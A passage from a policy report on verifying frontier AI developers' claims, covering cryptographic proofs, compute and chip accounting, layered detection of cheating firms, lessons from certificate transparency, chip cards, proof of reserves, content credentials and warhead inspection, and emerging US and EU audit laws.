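Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, describe a proof about training data that takes less computation than proving every training step. An authority such as a hospital signs a dataset, and the developer proves that an answer came from a model tied to that dataset. They report that generating a proof takes less than a second. But the guarantee is statistical, and it concerns whether the model was trained on the approved data, while rivals would need evidence that it was not trained on anything else.

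The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues comes closer to this. It applies the dataset scan described earlier to a random sample, so the developer proves only that a public classifier found nothing forbidden in the documents the auditor picked. As with sampled answers, 3,000 clean results would give about 95 per cent confidence that the classifier would flag fewer than one in 1,000 documents across the dataset. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain up to a million forbidden ones. Sampling can therefore support a limit on how much of the data is dangerous, but not a promise to use none.

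### Accounting for chips, memory and power

To find undeclared training, a verifier has to account for the chips themselves. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do. The verifier checks the register, for example by rerunning parts of declared jobs, and then works out whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

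The share of computing that a developer leaves unexplained may have to be very small. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A company with a million such chips has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, so it could hide the run in 0.8 per cent of them. Accounting for 99 per cent of the company's computing would not rule out a run of this size, though it would rule out one ten times as large.

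Rerunning jobs also requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They think limiting the connections between groups of chips is more promising. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. The slow connection would be enough to send text to users, but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. The verifier would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to see any code, and existing technology would need only minor changes.

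A more ambitious option is a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how such processors could issue "receipts" showing what data went into a job and how the chips processed it. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processors would need access to the chip's data, an accurate clock and the ability to block forbidden uses. Both sides would have to trust that nobody had altered the processors or stolen their keys. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

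Another proposal would avoid new hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Mauricio Baker of RAND suggested at the workshop using proofs of memory erasure as a foundation for showing what a data centre is doing. In a basic version, the verifier sends enough random data to fill a chip's memory, then asks what is stored at randomly chosen positions. Random data can't be compressed, so a developer that kept a secret model in 10 per cent of the memory would have to discard 10 per cent of the data. It would then have a 1 in 38,000 chance (0.9¹⁰⁰) of answering 100 questions correctly without guessing. After a successful test, the verifier knows that the memory contains nothing else and can watch the developer load the declared job.

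The test works only if the verifier knows how much memory there is and the developer can't quickly fetch the missing data from somewhere else. It also can't rule out a copy of the secret model in another building. The method is still at the proposal stage for AI data centres.

A verifier can place power sensors outside the servers, so it doesn't need to trust reports from the developer's own chips. The sensors' measurements are coarse, which protects commercial secrets but makes it harder to tell one job from another. Researchers at the workshop discussed early work on recognising broad types of job from a chip's power use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work well against a government trying to disguise its activity, unless the verifier also had temporary access to the code and could learn what each declared job looked like. Sensors may be more useful for detecting activity in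 a supposedly idle building than for identifying what its chips are doing.

### Why combine several layers?

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips used for several months. Their paper has not yet been formally peer reviewed.

| Layer | What it could catch | Main weakness |
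|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Code, data or models that differ from those declared | Unsolved technical problems and possibly untrustworthy suppliers |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters, with partial reruns | Jobs that nobody can reproduce, and computing missing from the declarations | Needs new sensors and separate, trusted computers |
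| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a willing employee knows about | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of any violation | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden data centres | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

In principle, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. In practice each is likely to have gaps, and a cheat who defeats the sensors still has to worry about employees. The two-firm example shows how weak layers can add up. Assume that each layer independently catches 30 per cent of cheating, has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and ends the agreement whenever it raises an alarm:

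| Number of layers | Cheating detected | False-alarm rate | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% | 55% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% | 57% |
| 6 | 88% | 26% | 63% |

One or two layers are too weak to sustain restraint, but three are enough. With six, cheating is a poor choice, but there is about a one in four chance that a false alarm will start a race between honest firms. The parties could reduce this risk by investigating alarms before acting on them. If an investigation confirmed 90 per cent of real violations and cleared 90 per cent of false alarms, the six layers would still expose 79 per cent of cheating, and the false-alarm rate would fall to less than 3 per cent. Real layers would be less independent than this calculation assumes. For example, a government that could intimidate employees would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

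The layers would also become available at different times. Baker and colleagues think the three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Most other methods need years of research, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that specialised verification chips are six to ten years away. Even their 36-month estimate, counted from June 2026, ends in mid-2029. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, so an agreement made before then would probably have to rely mainly on inspectors, employees and intelligence agencies.

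### Hidden sites, antitrust law and outsiders

Hidden data centres limit what other checks can achieve. If a cheat has a 50 per cent chance of hiding a site from every check, even perfect checks elsewhere detect only half of all cheating. In the two-firm example, this is just enough if there are no false alarms. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors would still have to find chips sold before tracking began. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

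Competition law is an obstacle even if verification works perfectly. In the United States and the European Union, rivals generally may not agree to restrict output or hold back new products, and a pact to slow AI development could look like such an agreement. In 1969, the US government sued the country's largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. Zero-knowledge proofs would reduce the need for AI companies to exchange sensitive information, but they would not make an unlawful agreement lawful. A limit set by law, or an explicit exemption from competition law, would be safer for the companies. However, Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

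Firms outside the agreement can also make restraint less attractive to those inside it. If an outsider's progress cut the payoff from joint restraint from 3 to 2 and left the other payoffs unchanged, the checks would have to catch at least 75 per cent of cheating instead of 50. If the payoff fell to 1, restraint would be no better than racing. Fortune (2026) describes a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage, and reports that some experts favour an agreement like those on nuclear arms. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

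An agreement might not need to include every developer at first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a firm that is behind can develop at full speed without adding to the risk until it catches up. If this is roughly true of AI, the leading developers could start with an agreement among themselves, but they would have to bring in other firms before those firms caught up.

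## How did similar practices spread, or fail to, in other industries?

Companies in other industries already pay for evidence that mainly reassures other people. Website certificates now appear in public logs, and US payment cards carry chips, largely because browser makers and card networks could penalise anyone who refused. Cryptocurrency exchanges, media companies and nuclear powers have had comparable tools for years, but nobody has been both able and willing to require them, and they have spread less or not at all.

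### Public logs of website certificates

When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to the site's domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011, browsers trusted about 600 authorities, and any of them could issue a valid certificate for any website. The system was therefore only as secure as its weakest authority, as the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explained in *Operation Black Tulip*.

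That year an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that investigators found traces of the attack from 17 June and identified 531 false certificates for 344 domain names. The intruder issued the first on 10 July. According to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*, someone used a false certificate for Google to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran, at about 300,000 internet addresses.

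An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year. The company had no complete record of the false certificates, so browser makers could not block them one by one. They withdrew trust from everything DigiNotar had issued, and the company went bankrupt in September 2011.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), by three Google engineers, proposed a remedy that did not depend on better audits. All certificates would be recorded in public logs, which domain owners could search for certificates they had not requested. The logs can't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they make it much harder to hide.

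Each log is a Merkle tree. Suppose it holds seven certificates. The operator hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single root hash remains, then signs it. To prove that certificate 4 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the hash of certificate 3, the joint hash of certificates 1 and 2, and the joint hash of certificates 5 to 7. Anyone can combine these with the hash of certificate 4 and check that the result equals the root. Many logs now hold more than two billion certificates, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*. A proof for a log of that size takes about 31 hashes, or one kilobyte.

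The tree also shows whether the operator has changed earlier entries. When the log held only four certificates, its root was the joint hash of certificates 1 to 4. The operator can later supply the joint hash of certificates 5 to 7. If combining that hash with the old root gives the current root, the first four certificates have not changed.

Updating the tree takes time, so the operator first returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. The website passes this promise to the browser, which checks the signature. In 2018, the check took Chrome about two milliseconds on average, according to *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues.

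### How browser makers enforced logging

Few certificate authorities used the logs at first. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser et al., 2018) notes that they had reasons not to, including privacy and protecting their business. But Google made the most popular browser and could penalise websites whose certificates were missing from the logs.

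Chrome introduced its logging requirement in stages. From January 2015, it stopped displaying a company's name beside its web address if the company's expensive "extended validation" certificate had not been logged. Google had announced this in September 2013, but most certificate authorities waited until the month before the deadline to comply. In 2016, Chrome began requiring logging for new certificates from Symantec, an authority that had issued certificates improperly.

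In October 2016, Google announced that its logging rule would cover all new certificates from October 2017. Logging remained fairly limited. Sleevi (2017) explained in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* that Google postponed the deadline in April 2017 so that it could better support other browsers. The final rule covers certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*. As that date approached, the five authorities that issued 99 per cent of certificates rapidly increased their logging. One of them, the nonprofit Let's Encrypt, began logging more than two million certificates a day in March 2018.

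Chrome started blocking websites that broke its rule requiring certificates to be logged on 24 July 2018, according to a US government notice, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*. In the week ending 2 September, 99.5 per cent of connections covered by the rule complied. Apple planned a similar rule for certificates issued after October 2018. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) reports that Chrome and Apple's Safari, which both accept only logged certificates, have a combined market share of over 90 per cent. Firefox followed on desktop computers only in February 2025 (Keeler, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, 2025).

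Some of this happened without threats. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies, logged its customers' certificates even though browsers did not require it for most of them. In early 2018, it accounted for 42 per cent of the compliant sites among the 10,000 most popular.

Stark and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, say the error rate was low partly because a few authorities did the work and website owners had to do nothing. An earlier security measure, public key pinning, required each owner to set it up correctly. Few did, and Chrome dropped it.

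Google also took a risk by going first. When Chrome blocked a site under its logging requirement, about half of users clicked through the warning. Others tried a rival browser, including one who wrote, "I had to download another browser, which im starting to like."

Logging was expensive for the operators, too. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports that the annual cloud costs of Let's Encrypt's logs were approaching seven figures, which had discouraged other organisations from running their own. Let's Encrypt has switched to a cheaper design, and the first log to use it costs about $10,000 a year to run.

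Companies also lost some secrecy. A logged certificate can reveal the name of an internal system or an unannounced product, and Scheitle and colleagues found that strangers scanned newly logged test sites within minutes. Symantec let customers remove parts of their domain names from the logged version, but Chrome rejected the resulting certificates. The logging rule survived these objections, perhaps because the logs exposed names but not the keys that protect the websites.

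Certificate Transparency, as deployed, gives weaker guarantees than its cryptography allows. Treitz (2026) reports in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that none of the browsers considered checks that a certificate is in the log, partly because asking the log operator would reveal which websites a person visits. Browsers rely instead on operators' signed promises to log the certificate, usually from at least two logs. A certificate authority that colluded with those operators could still hide a false certificate. Google looks for this by checking promises that some Chrome users have agreed to share, and Treitz shows that such auditing can remove the need to assume an honest log.

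### Chip cards and the cost of fraud

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip computes a new code each time from a secret key that stays on the card. Europay, Mastercard and Visa developed the standard for these chips in the 1990s, and it was routine in much of Europe long before it reached the United States.

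One reason for the delay was that the bank that issued a card usually covered the loss when someone used a counterfeit in a shop. If a shop spent $500 a year on chip terminals and they prevented $2,000 of fraud, for example, the bank would get the $2,000 saving.

In August 2011, Visa announced that it would change this rule in the United States, and the other large networks adopted similar plans. From October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card generally fell on whichever side had not adopted the chip. If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could read only the stripe, the shop paid. The shop in the example could now save $2,000 by spending $500. The rule did not force anyone to change, so a café that lost $50 a year to counterfeits could reasonably keep its old terminal.

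In late 2013, criminals stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target. The theft made the problem more urgent, but Visa had already set its deadline for chip cards. Visa reported that the number of US shops and other locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.1 million in December 2018, and that losses from counterfeit cards fell by 76 per cent at merchants that had upgraded. Replacing petrol pumps was more expensive, and the networks postponed the deadline for them from 2017 to 2020 and then to April 2021.

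Some of the fraud moved to remote purchases, which do not use the chip. The Federal Reserve estimated that from 2015 to 2016, fraud on cards used in person fell from $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion, while fraud on remote purchases rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

### Proof of reserves after FTX

FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. It had passed customers' deposits to a trading firm with the same founder, and about $8 billion was missing. Within weeks, Binance and several other exchanges published "proof of reserves" to show that they still held their customers' coins.

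These proofs compare what an exchange has with what it owes its customers. To show what it has, the exchange identifies its addresses on a public blockchain and demonstrates that it controls them, for example by signing a message. To show what it owes, it puts every customer's balance into a Merkle tree. The Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed a design about a decade ago in which each node of the tree also carries the sum of the balances below it.

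Suppose an exchange owes four customers 5, 3, 8 and 4 coins. The root shows a total of 20. The first customer receives the second customer's hash and balance, along with the joint hash of the other two and their total of 12. She can then check the hashes and confirm that 5 + 3 + 12 = 20, but she also learns her neighbour's balance. An exchange with only 14 coins could also invent a customer with a balance of −6 to bring the total down to 14. Most real customers would see only subtotals, which might all be positive.

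Zero-knowledge proofs can fix both problems. *Provisions*, a 2015 paper by Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, showed how an exchange could prove that its reserves cover its customers' balances without revealing its addresses or any balance. In February 2023, Binance added a zero-knowledge proof to its system to show that no balance in the tree is negative and that the total is correct.

The exchange can still omit accounts, so the method relies on customers to check that theirs are included. If 0.5 per cent of customers check and the exchange omits 1,000 accounts, the chance that nobody notices is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If it omits ten very large accounts, the chance is 95 per cent, assuming that their owners are no more likely to check than anyone else.

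Even a complete proof reveals little about the exchange's other liabilities, such as bank loans and unpaid taxes. A company can hold every coin it owes its customers and still be insolvent, and in a bankruptcy other creditors might claim those coins. It can also borrow coins shortly before the proof and return them afterwards. Still, a complete and honest proof would have been useful at FTX, which did not have enough coins to match its customers' balances.

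Binance hired the accounting firm Mazars to check its first figures. The December 2022 report covered only bitcoin and was not an audit. Mazars carried out agreed steps and reported the results without giving an opinion on Binance's finances. Later that month, Mazars stopped this work for all its cryptocurrency clients, citing concerns about how the public understood the reports. In March 2023, the US audit regulator warned investors that such reports were not audits. An accountant paid for a narrow finding has good reason to worry if the public reads it as a guarantee of solvency.

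Several large exchanges still publish these proofs regularly at their own expense. Regulators could require them everywhere, but most have relied on other rules, such as making exchanges keep customers' assets separate from their own. Customers could withdraw their money from exchanges that don't publish proofs, but those who don't understand the proofs have little reason to.

### Labels that disappear from photographs

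Content Credentials are signed records attached to photographs, videos and sound files. They show where a file came from and how it was edited, and can also show that an AI system made it. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the consortium behind the standard in February 2021, in response to growing concern about manipulated media rather than a single scandal. Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI joined later. Leica released the first camera with the feature in 2023, and Google added it to the Pixel 10 phone in 2025.

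There is no good estimate of the share of new images that carry credentials, and the evidence on whether credentials survive being shared online is discouraging. When OpenAI started attaching them to generated images in 2024, it warned that most social media platforms removed them and that taking a screenshot would too. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, in a description they had to open. The publication Indicator tested 516 AI-generated posts that year and found that platforms had labelled only about 30 per cent.

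Companies bear the cost of attaching and preserving photo credentials, while most of the benefit goes to viewers, who seldom ask for them. A missing credential is also very weak evidence that a photograph is fake, as long as most genuine photographs have none. Chrome could require logging for new website certificates because a few authorities issued nearly all of them, but a platform that rejected photographs without credentials would turn away most of its users.

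A valid signature can also accompany a false claim. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its camera certificates after a photographer showed that a Nikon camera would sign an image it had not taken. California has since passed a law requiring large platforms to detect and display provenance data from 2027, so adoption may soon depend less on goodwill.

### Zero-knowledge inspection of warheads

Arms inspectors face a problem closer to AI's, because the object they need to check is secret. To confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads instead of dummies, inspectors would have to measure the warheads, and the measurements could reveal the design. In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to check warheads without revealing their design.

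The inspector has one warhead that she accepts as genuine, and the host country claims that a second is identical. A machine sends neutrons through each object, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with enough counts to bring it to a fixed total if the warhead is genuine. If 640 neutrons should reach a particular detector and the total is 1,000, the host loads 360. Every detector therefore ends near 1,000 for a genuine warhead, whatever its design.

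A dummy that lets 700 neutrons through would produce a total of 1,060 instead of 1,000. Counts of this size typically vary by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) through chance alone, so one such result would prove little. With ten times as many neutrons, the gap would be 600 and the chance variation about 100. The host also varies the loaded counts at random, so that the variation in the total reveals nothing either.

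A dishonest host could load one set of detectors to suit the dummy, so the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. If she puts the doctored set behind the other object, both objects fail. As in the map protocol, a cheating host has an even chance of being caught in each round and is very unlikely to go undetected over many rounds.

In 2016, researchers at Princeton used this method to compare arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. In 2018, a group at MIT also used stand-ins for warheads to demonstrate a related technique that can distinguish isotopes as well. Nobody has published a test on a real warhead. Both sides would have to trust the equipment, and the inspector would need confidence in the first warhead, which might come from choosing it at random from missiles on active duty.

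No treaty uses the method, mainly because none has required it. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in February 2026, restricted deployed warheads. Inspectors could count covered objects on a missile without learning what was inside them. An agreement to dismantle individual warheads, including those in storage, would require the method, but no outside body can force nuclear powers to sign one.

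### Which conditions recur?

| Case | Trigger | Who bore the cost | Who could compel adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate logs | DigiNotar breach, 2011 | Certificate authorities, log operators and browser makers | Browser makers | Nearly universal for public websites |
| US chip cards | Counterfeit fraud, then the Target breach of 2013 | Banks and shops | Card networks, through liability | From 392,000 to 3.1 million locations in about three years |
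| Proof of reserves | FTX's collapse, 2022 | Exchanges | Regulators, though most have not | Several large exchanges, with important gaps |
| Content Credentials | General concern about manipulated media | Device makers, software companies and platforms | Large platforms, and California from 2027 | Many members, but labels often disappear |
| Warhead verification | Hopes for deeper arms cuts | Governments | Nobody | Laboratory experiments only |

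The practices that spread differ most clearly from those that did not in having a gatekeeper that could penalise refusal and chose to do so. Browser makers and card networks penalised refusal without a new law, and they had their own reasons to act. Google's users were among DigiNotar's victims, and card networks depend on people trusting their cards.

A scandal helps to start adoption but is not enough to complete it. Seven years passed between the DigiNotar breach and Chrome's general rule on certificate logs, and FTX's collapse, which was at least as famous, did not complete adoption either. A liability rule was very effective in spreading chip cards, but certificate logs spread without one. Low cost is not essential either, since American shops replaced millions of terminals to accept chip cards. It matters more that whoever pays for the change would lose more without it.

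All five methods establish a narrow claim. This worked well where the claim closely matched the harm, as with counterfeit cards. Proof of reserves was less satisfactory because depositors wanted to know whether an exchange was solvent, and the proof established only part of that.

### Where AI differs

As in the certificate business, a handful of frontier AI companies could do most of the work, and their customers would not have to install anything complicated. A proof of model identity is also about as narrow as an entry in a certificate log. But a customer who reads "verified model" may think it means "safe model", the kind of misunderstanding that worried Mazars.

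Checking would be much harder to build into ordinary use of AI than into web browsing. A browser checks a log's signature almost instantly, but FlashProve is too slow to use on every answer, so a gatekeeper for AI would probably have to rely on samples, signatures or attestations. AI developers' secrets are also more valuable than the domain names that certificate logs expose.

A threat to exclude an AI developer may be weaker if the developer is large. Browser makers could remove the certificate authority DigiNotar because it was small. ENISA pointed out that Comodo, which had about a quarter of the market, had suffered a similar attack that year, and that certificate authorities of this size were arguably "too large to fail". A gatekeeper that cut off one of the leading AI developers would disrupt many of its own customers.

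Liability would also be harder to assign than it is for card fraud. A counterfeit purchase has a known price, and the card networks can tell whether the shop had a chip terminal. Harm from an AI model may come much later, involve several companies and cost more than any of them could pay.

### How much can five cases show?

These five cases are all well known and resemble the AI problem in some way, so they are not a random sample, and obscure schemes that failed are missing. Even a perfect match between a condition and success could easily be a coincidence. Two of the five practices became standard. An irrelevant condition present in exactly two cases would have a 1 in 10 chance of being present in those two. With five such conditions, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵), assuming they are independent.

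The history of certificate logging is better evidence than the comparison, because the same certificate authorities faced several deadlines. They largely ignored distant ones and acted shortly before Chrome was due to penalise them, which makes it fairly likely that enforcement caused much of the adoption. This history is weaker evidence about AI, where a gatekeeper might lack Google's market power or its willingness to risk losing users.

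## Who could make proof an expected practice?

A norm is a practice that firms follow because other firms do and because people expect it of them. Publishing a detailed safety document with each new AI model began as a norm. OpenAI and Anthropic did this for years before any law required it, and a developer that published nothing faced criticism but no fine. SB 53 then made the practice a legal duty, which a company has to meet whatever its rivals do. A technical standard is a shared description of how to do something, such as how to sign a model file, and doesn't by itself require anyone to do it.

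Whether a norm takes hold can depend on small differences between firms, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed with a model in 1978. Suppose there are six developers. A will publish commitments to its models whatever the others do, B will if one other developer does, C if two do, and so on up to F, which waits for all five. A starts, B follows, and soon all six have joined. Now suppose that B waits for two others instead. A publishes and nobody follows, although the other five firms have the same attitudes as before. A law, a large customer or an insurer could therefore have a large effect by getting just one firm to publish.

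### What can lawmakers and regulators require?

Illinois became the third US state with a frontier AI law, and the first to require annual outside audits, when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the law, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

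Audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* start in 2028 and cover the same large developers as SB 53. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for her work, including the unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to copy them or take notes. Her signed report must describe her methods, assess the developer's internal controls and state whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

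The audit rules neither mention cryptographic evidence nor exclude it. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which don't yet cover how to assess a zero-knowledge proof. Some simpler tools would suit the law well. An auditor who can't take records away could keep a cryptographic commitment to them, a string of a few dozen characters, and use it a year later to confirm that nobody had changed them. With added randomness, the commitment would reveal nothing about the records, so the developer would have little reason to treat it as forbidden copying. The act also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A developer could include a commitment to the model's weights in that file to show which weights produced the results.

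California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An applicant could propose cryptographic proofs, though the law doesn't mention them. Developers don't have to hire any of these organisations.

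CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an earlier draft under which courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless an injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in such a case but not conclusive. In another draft, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new commission would have written minimum and more advanced standards for audits. The agency will instead draw on standards that other organisations have already published, so those organisations will strongly influence whether proofs count.

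The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and keep the evidence for their findings for at least ten years. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also sets out a duty to report "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to the auditor. This could create some demand for proofs. If an audit covers whether the public receives the model that was tested, and the auditor cannot check this, she must say so in her report. A developer could avoid this by giving her a cryptographic commitment and a sample of verified answers.

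New York's RAISE Act offers less opportunity to make proof an expected practice, because the final version requires no outside audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The text on the New York State Senate website puts an office in the Department of Financial Services in charge of the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought the law closer to California's and gave the department broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that power to specify how developers keep their records, and could ask for cryptographic commitments to those records.

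The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to include proofs. A developer might offer them hoping to avoid a more intrusive request, but a regulator that can ask for source code has less need for proofs designed to keep it confidential. The act's recitals mention cryptographic methods, but as a way to show where AI-generated content came from.

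The AI Act also contains a reward like the one California dropped. A developer that follows an official European standard for its duties is presumed to comply with them. The voluntary code is a stopgap until such a standard exists. If the eventual standard accepted cryptographic evidence for duties that are precise enough, developers would have a clear legal reason to produce it.

| Law | Outside checks | Timing | Place for cryptographic evidence |
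|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory annual audit of large developers | From January 2028 | The audit rules don't mention it, but an auditor could use it |
| California SB 813 | Optional audits by approved organisations | Criteria due by January 2028 | Applicants may propose it |
| California AB 1405 | Registration and professional duties for auditors | From January 2029 | Possible, especially once a recognised standard exists |
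| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory audit | From January 2027 | Possible through the regulator's rules |
| EU AI Act | Evaluations by the Commission or its experts | Since August 2026 | Possible as a technical means of access, or through a future standard |

These laws don't mention proofs partly because they grew out of concern about training. Ansari points out that existing thresholds depend on the computation used to train a model and attach no obligation to inference. The most mature proofs concern inference, so they are not the obvious evidence of compliance with any legal duty.

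The lawyer Radoslavov wants regulators to go much further. His proposal, *ZKAP*, would turn measurable duties in the AI Act into equations and prove that each answer satisfies them, leaving concepts such as reasonableness and proportionality to human judgement. It is posted on a platform that the Commission hosts but isn't an official document, and he acknowledges that it has no working prototype and hasn't been independently reviewed. He expects proofs of under 2 MB that a regulator could check in milliseconds. FlashProve's proofs are about ten times as large and take 17 seconds to check, so his figures look optimistic for a large language model. He has filed patent applications, which could also make standards bodies wary.

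### What have companies promised voluntarily?

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported terms don't include cryptographic proof, and a company that broke them would face embarrassment but no court order.

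The accord could still help a norm form, because each company can now expect the others to have an outside auditor. If the auditors agreed on a common list of evidence that included model commitments, no developer would have to be the first to provide them. The companies could also agree on a much weaker list, since each is free to leave the accord.

The Frontier Model Forum is another possible place to agree on a list. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on safety practices, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. It could write a common format for model commitments fairly quickly because it already brings the relevant engineers together. It has limited power to enforce one, since a member that objected could leave.

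Developers' requests to governments are a sign of what they expect to become normal. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) asked for laws that would require developers to hire independent evaluators and to certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks. Evaluators would see unredacted reports and publish their own assessment, but could not disclose details such as a model's architecture. A government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient.

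None of the proposed duties involves cryptographic proof. Anthropic was already working on its internal prototype at the time and released FlashProve five months later, so it must have known about the idea. It most likely left proof out because it did not think the technology was ready to be required by law.

### Are there standards to follow?

Standards for signing models are the most advanced. The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 with help from Google and Nvidia. The software hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs it. A developer can use its own key or a free service called Sigstore, which confirms the signer's identity and records the signature in a transparency log.

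This is almost the first step of the earlier example, in which the developer logs a commitment to its model. But the software is mainly for people who download a model and want to check that nobody has tampered with it. It doesn't show which model is running on a company's servers. A developer with secret weights could publish the manifest without the files, but it would have to choose the file names carefully, because a name such as "part 1 of 400" would give a clue to the model's size. FlashProve also needs a different kind of commitment, so a developer that used both would have to prove that the two commitments are to the same weights.

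The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has done most of its relevant work on attestation. RFC 9334 defines the roles and terms but does not require anyone to use them. RFC 9711, from 2025, adds a standard format for a device's claims about itself. The IETF's SCITT group has been working on a way to record signed statements about software in transparency logs. An auditor's report on a model could be such a statement, but someone would still have to define what it should contain.

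The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It has also worked with researchers and companies on reference documents for zero-knowledge proofs, but by the end of 2025 it had not issued a standard for them. Companies can have their management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The certificate covers a company's procedures, not the outputs of its models. In 2025, ISO was preparing guidance on using zero-knowledge proofs to protect personal data.

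The lack of a standard for proofs about AI matters most to public buyers. US federal agencies must generally use encryption software that has passed tests against a NIST standard, FIPS 140, so suppliers pay for the tests. An agency that wanted proofs of model identity today would have no equivalent test to require in its contract.

### Is anyone asking to buy proofs?

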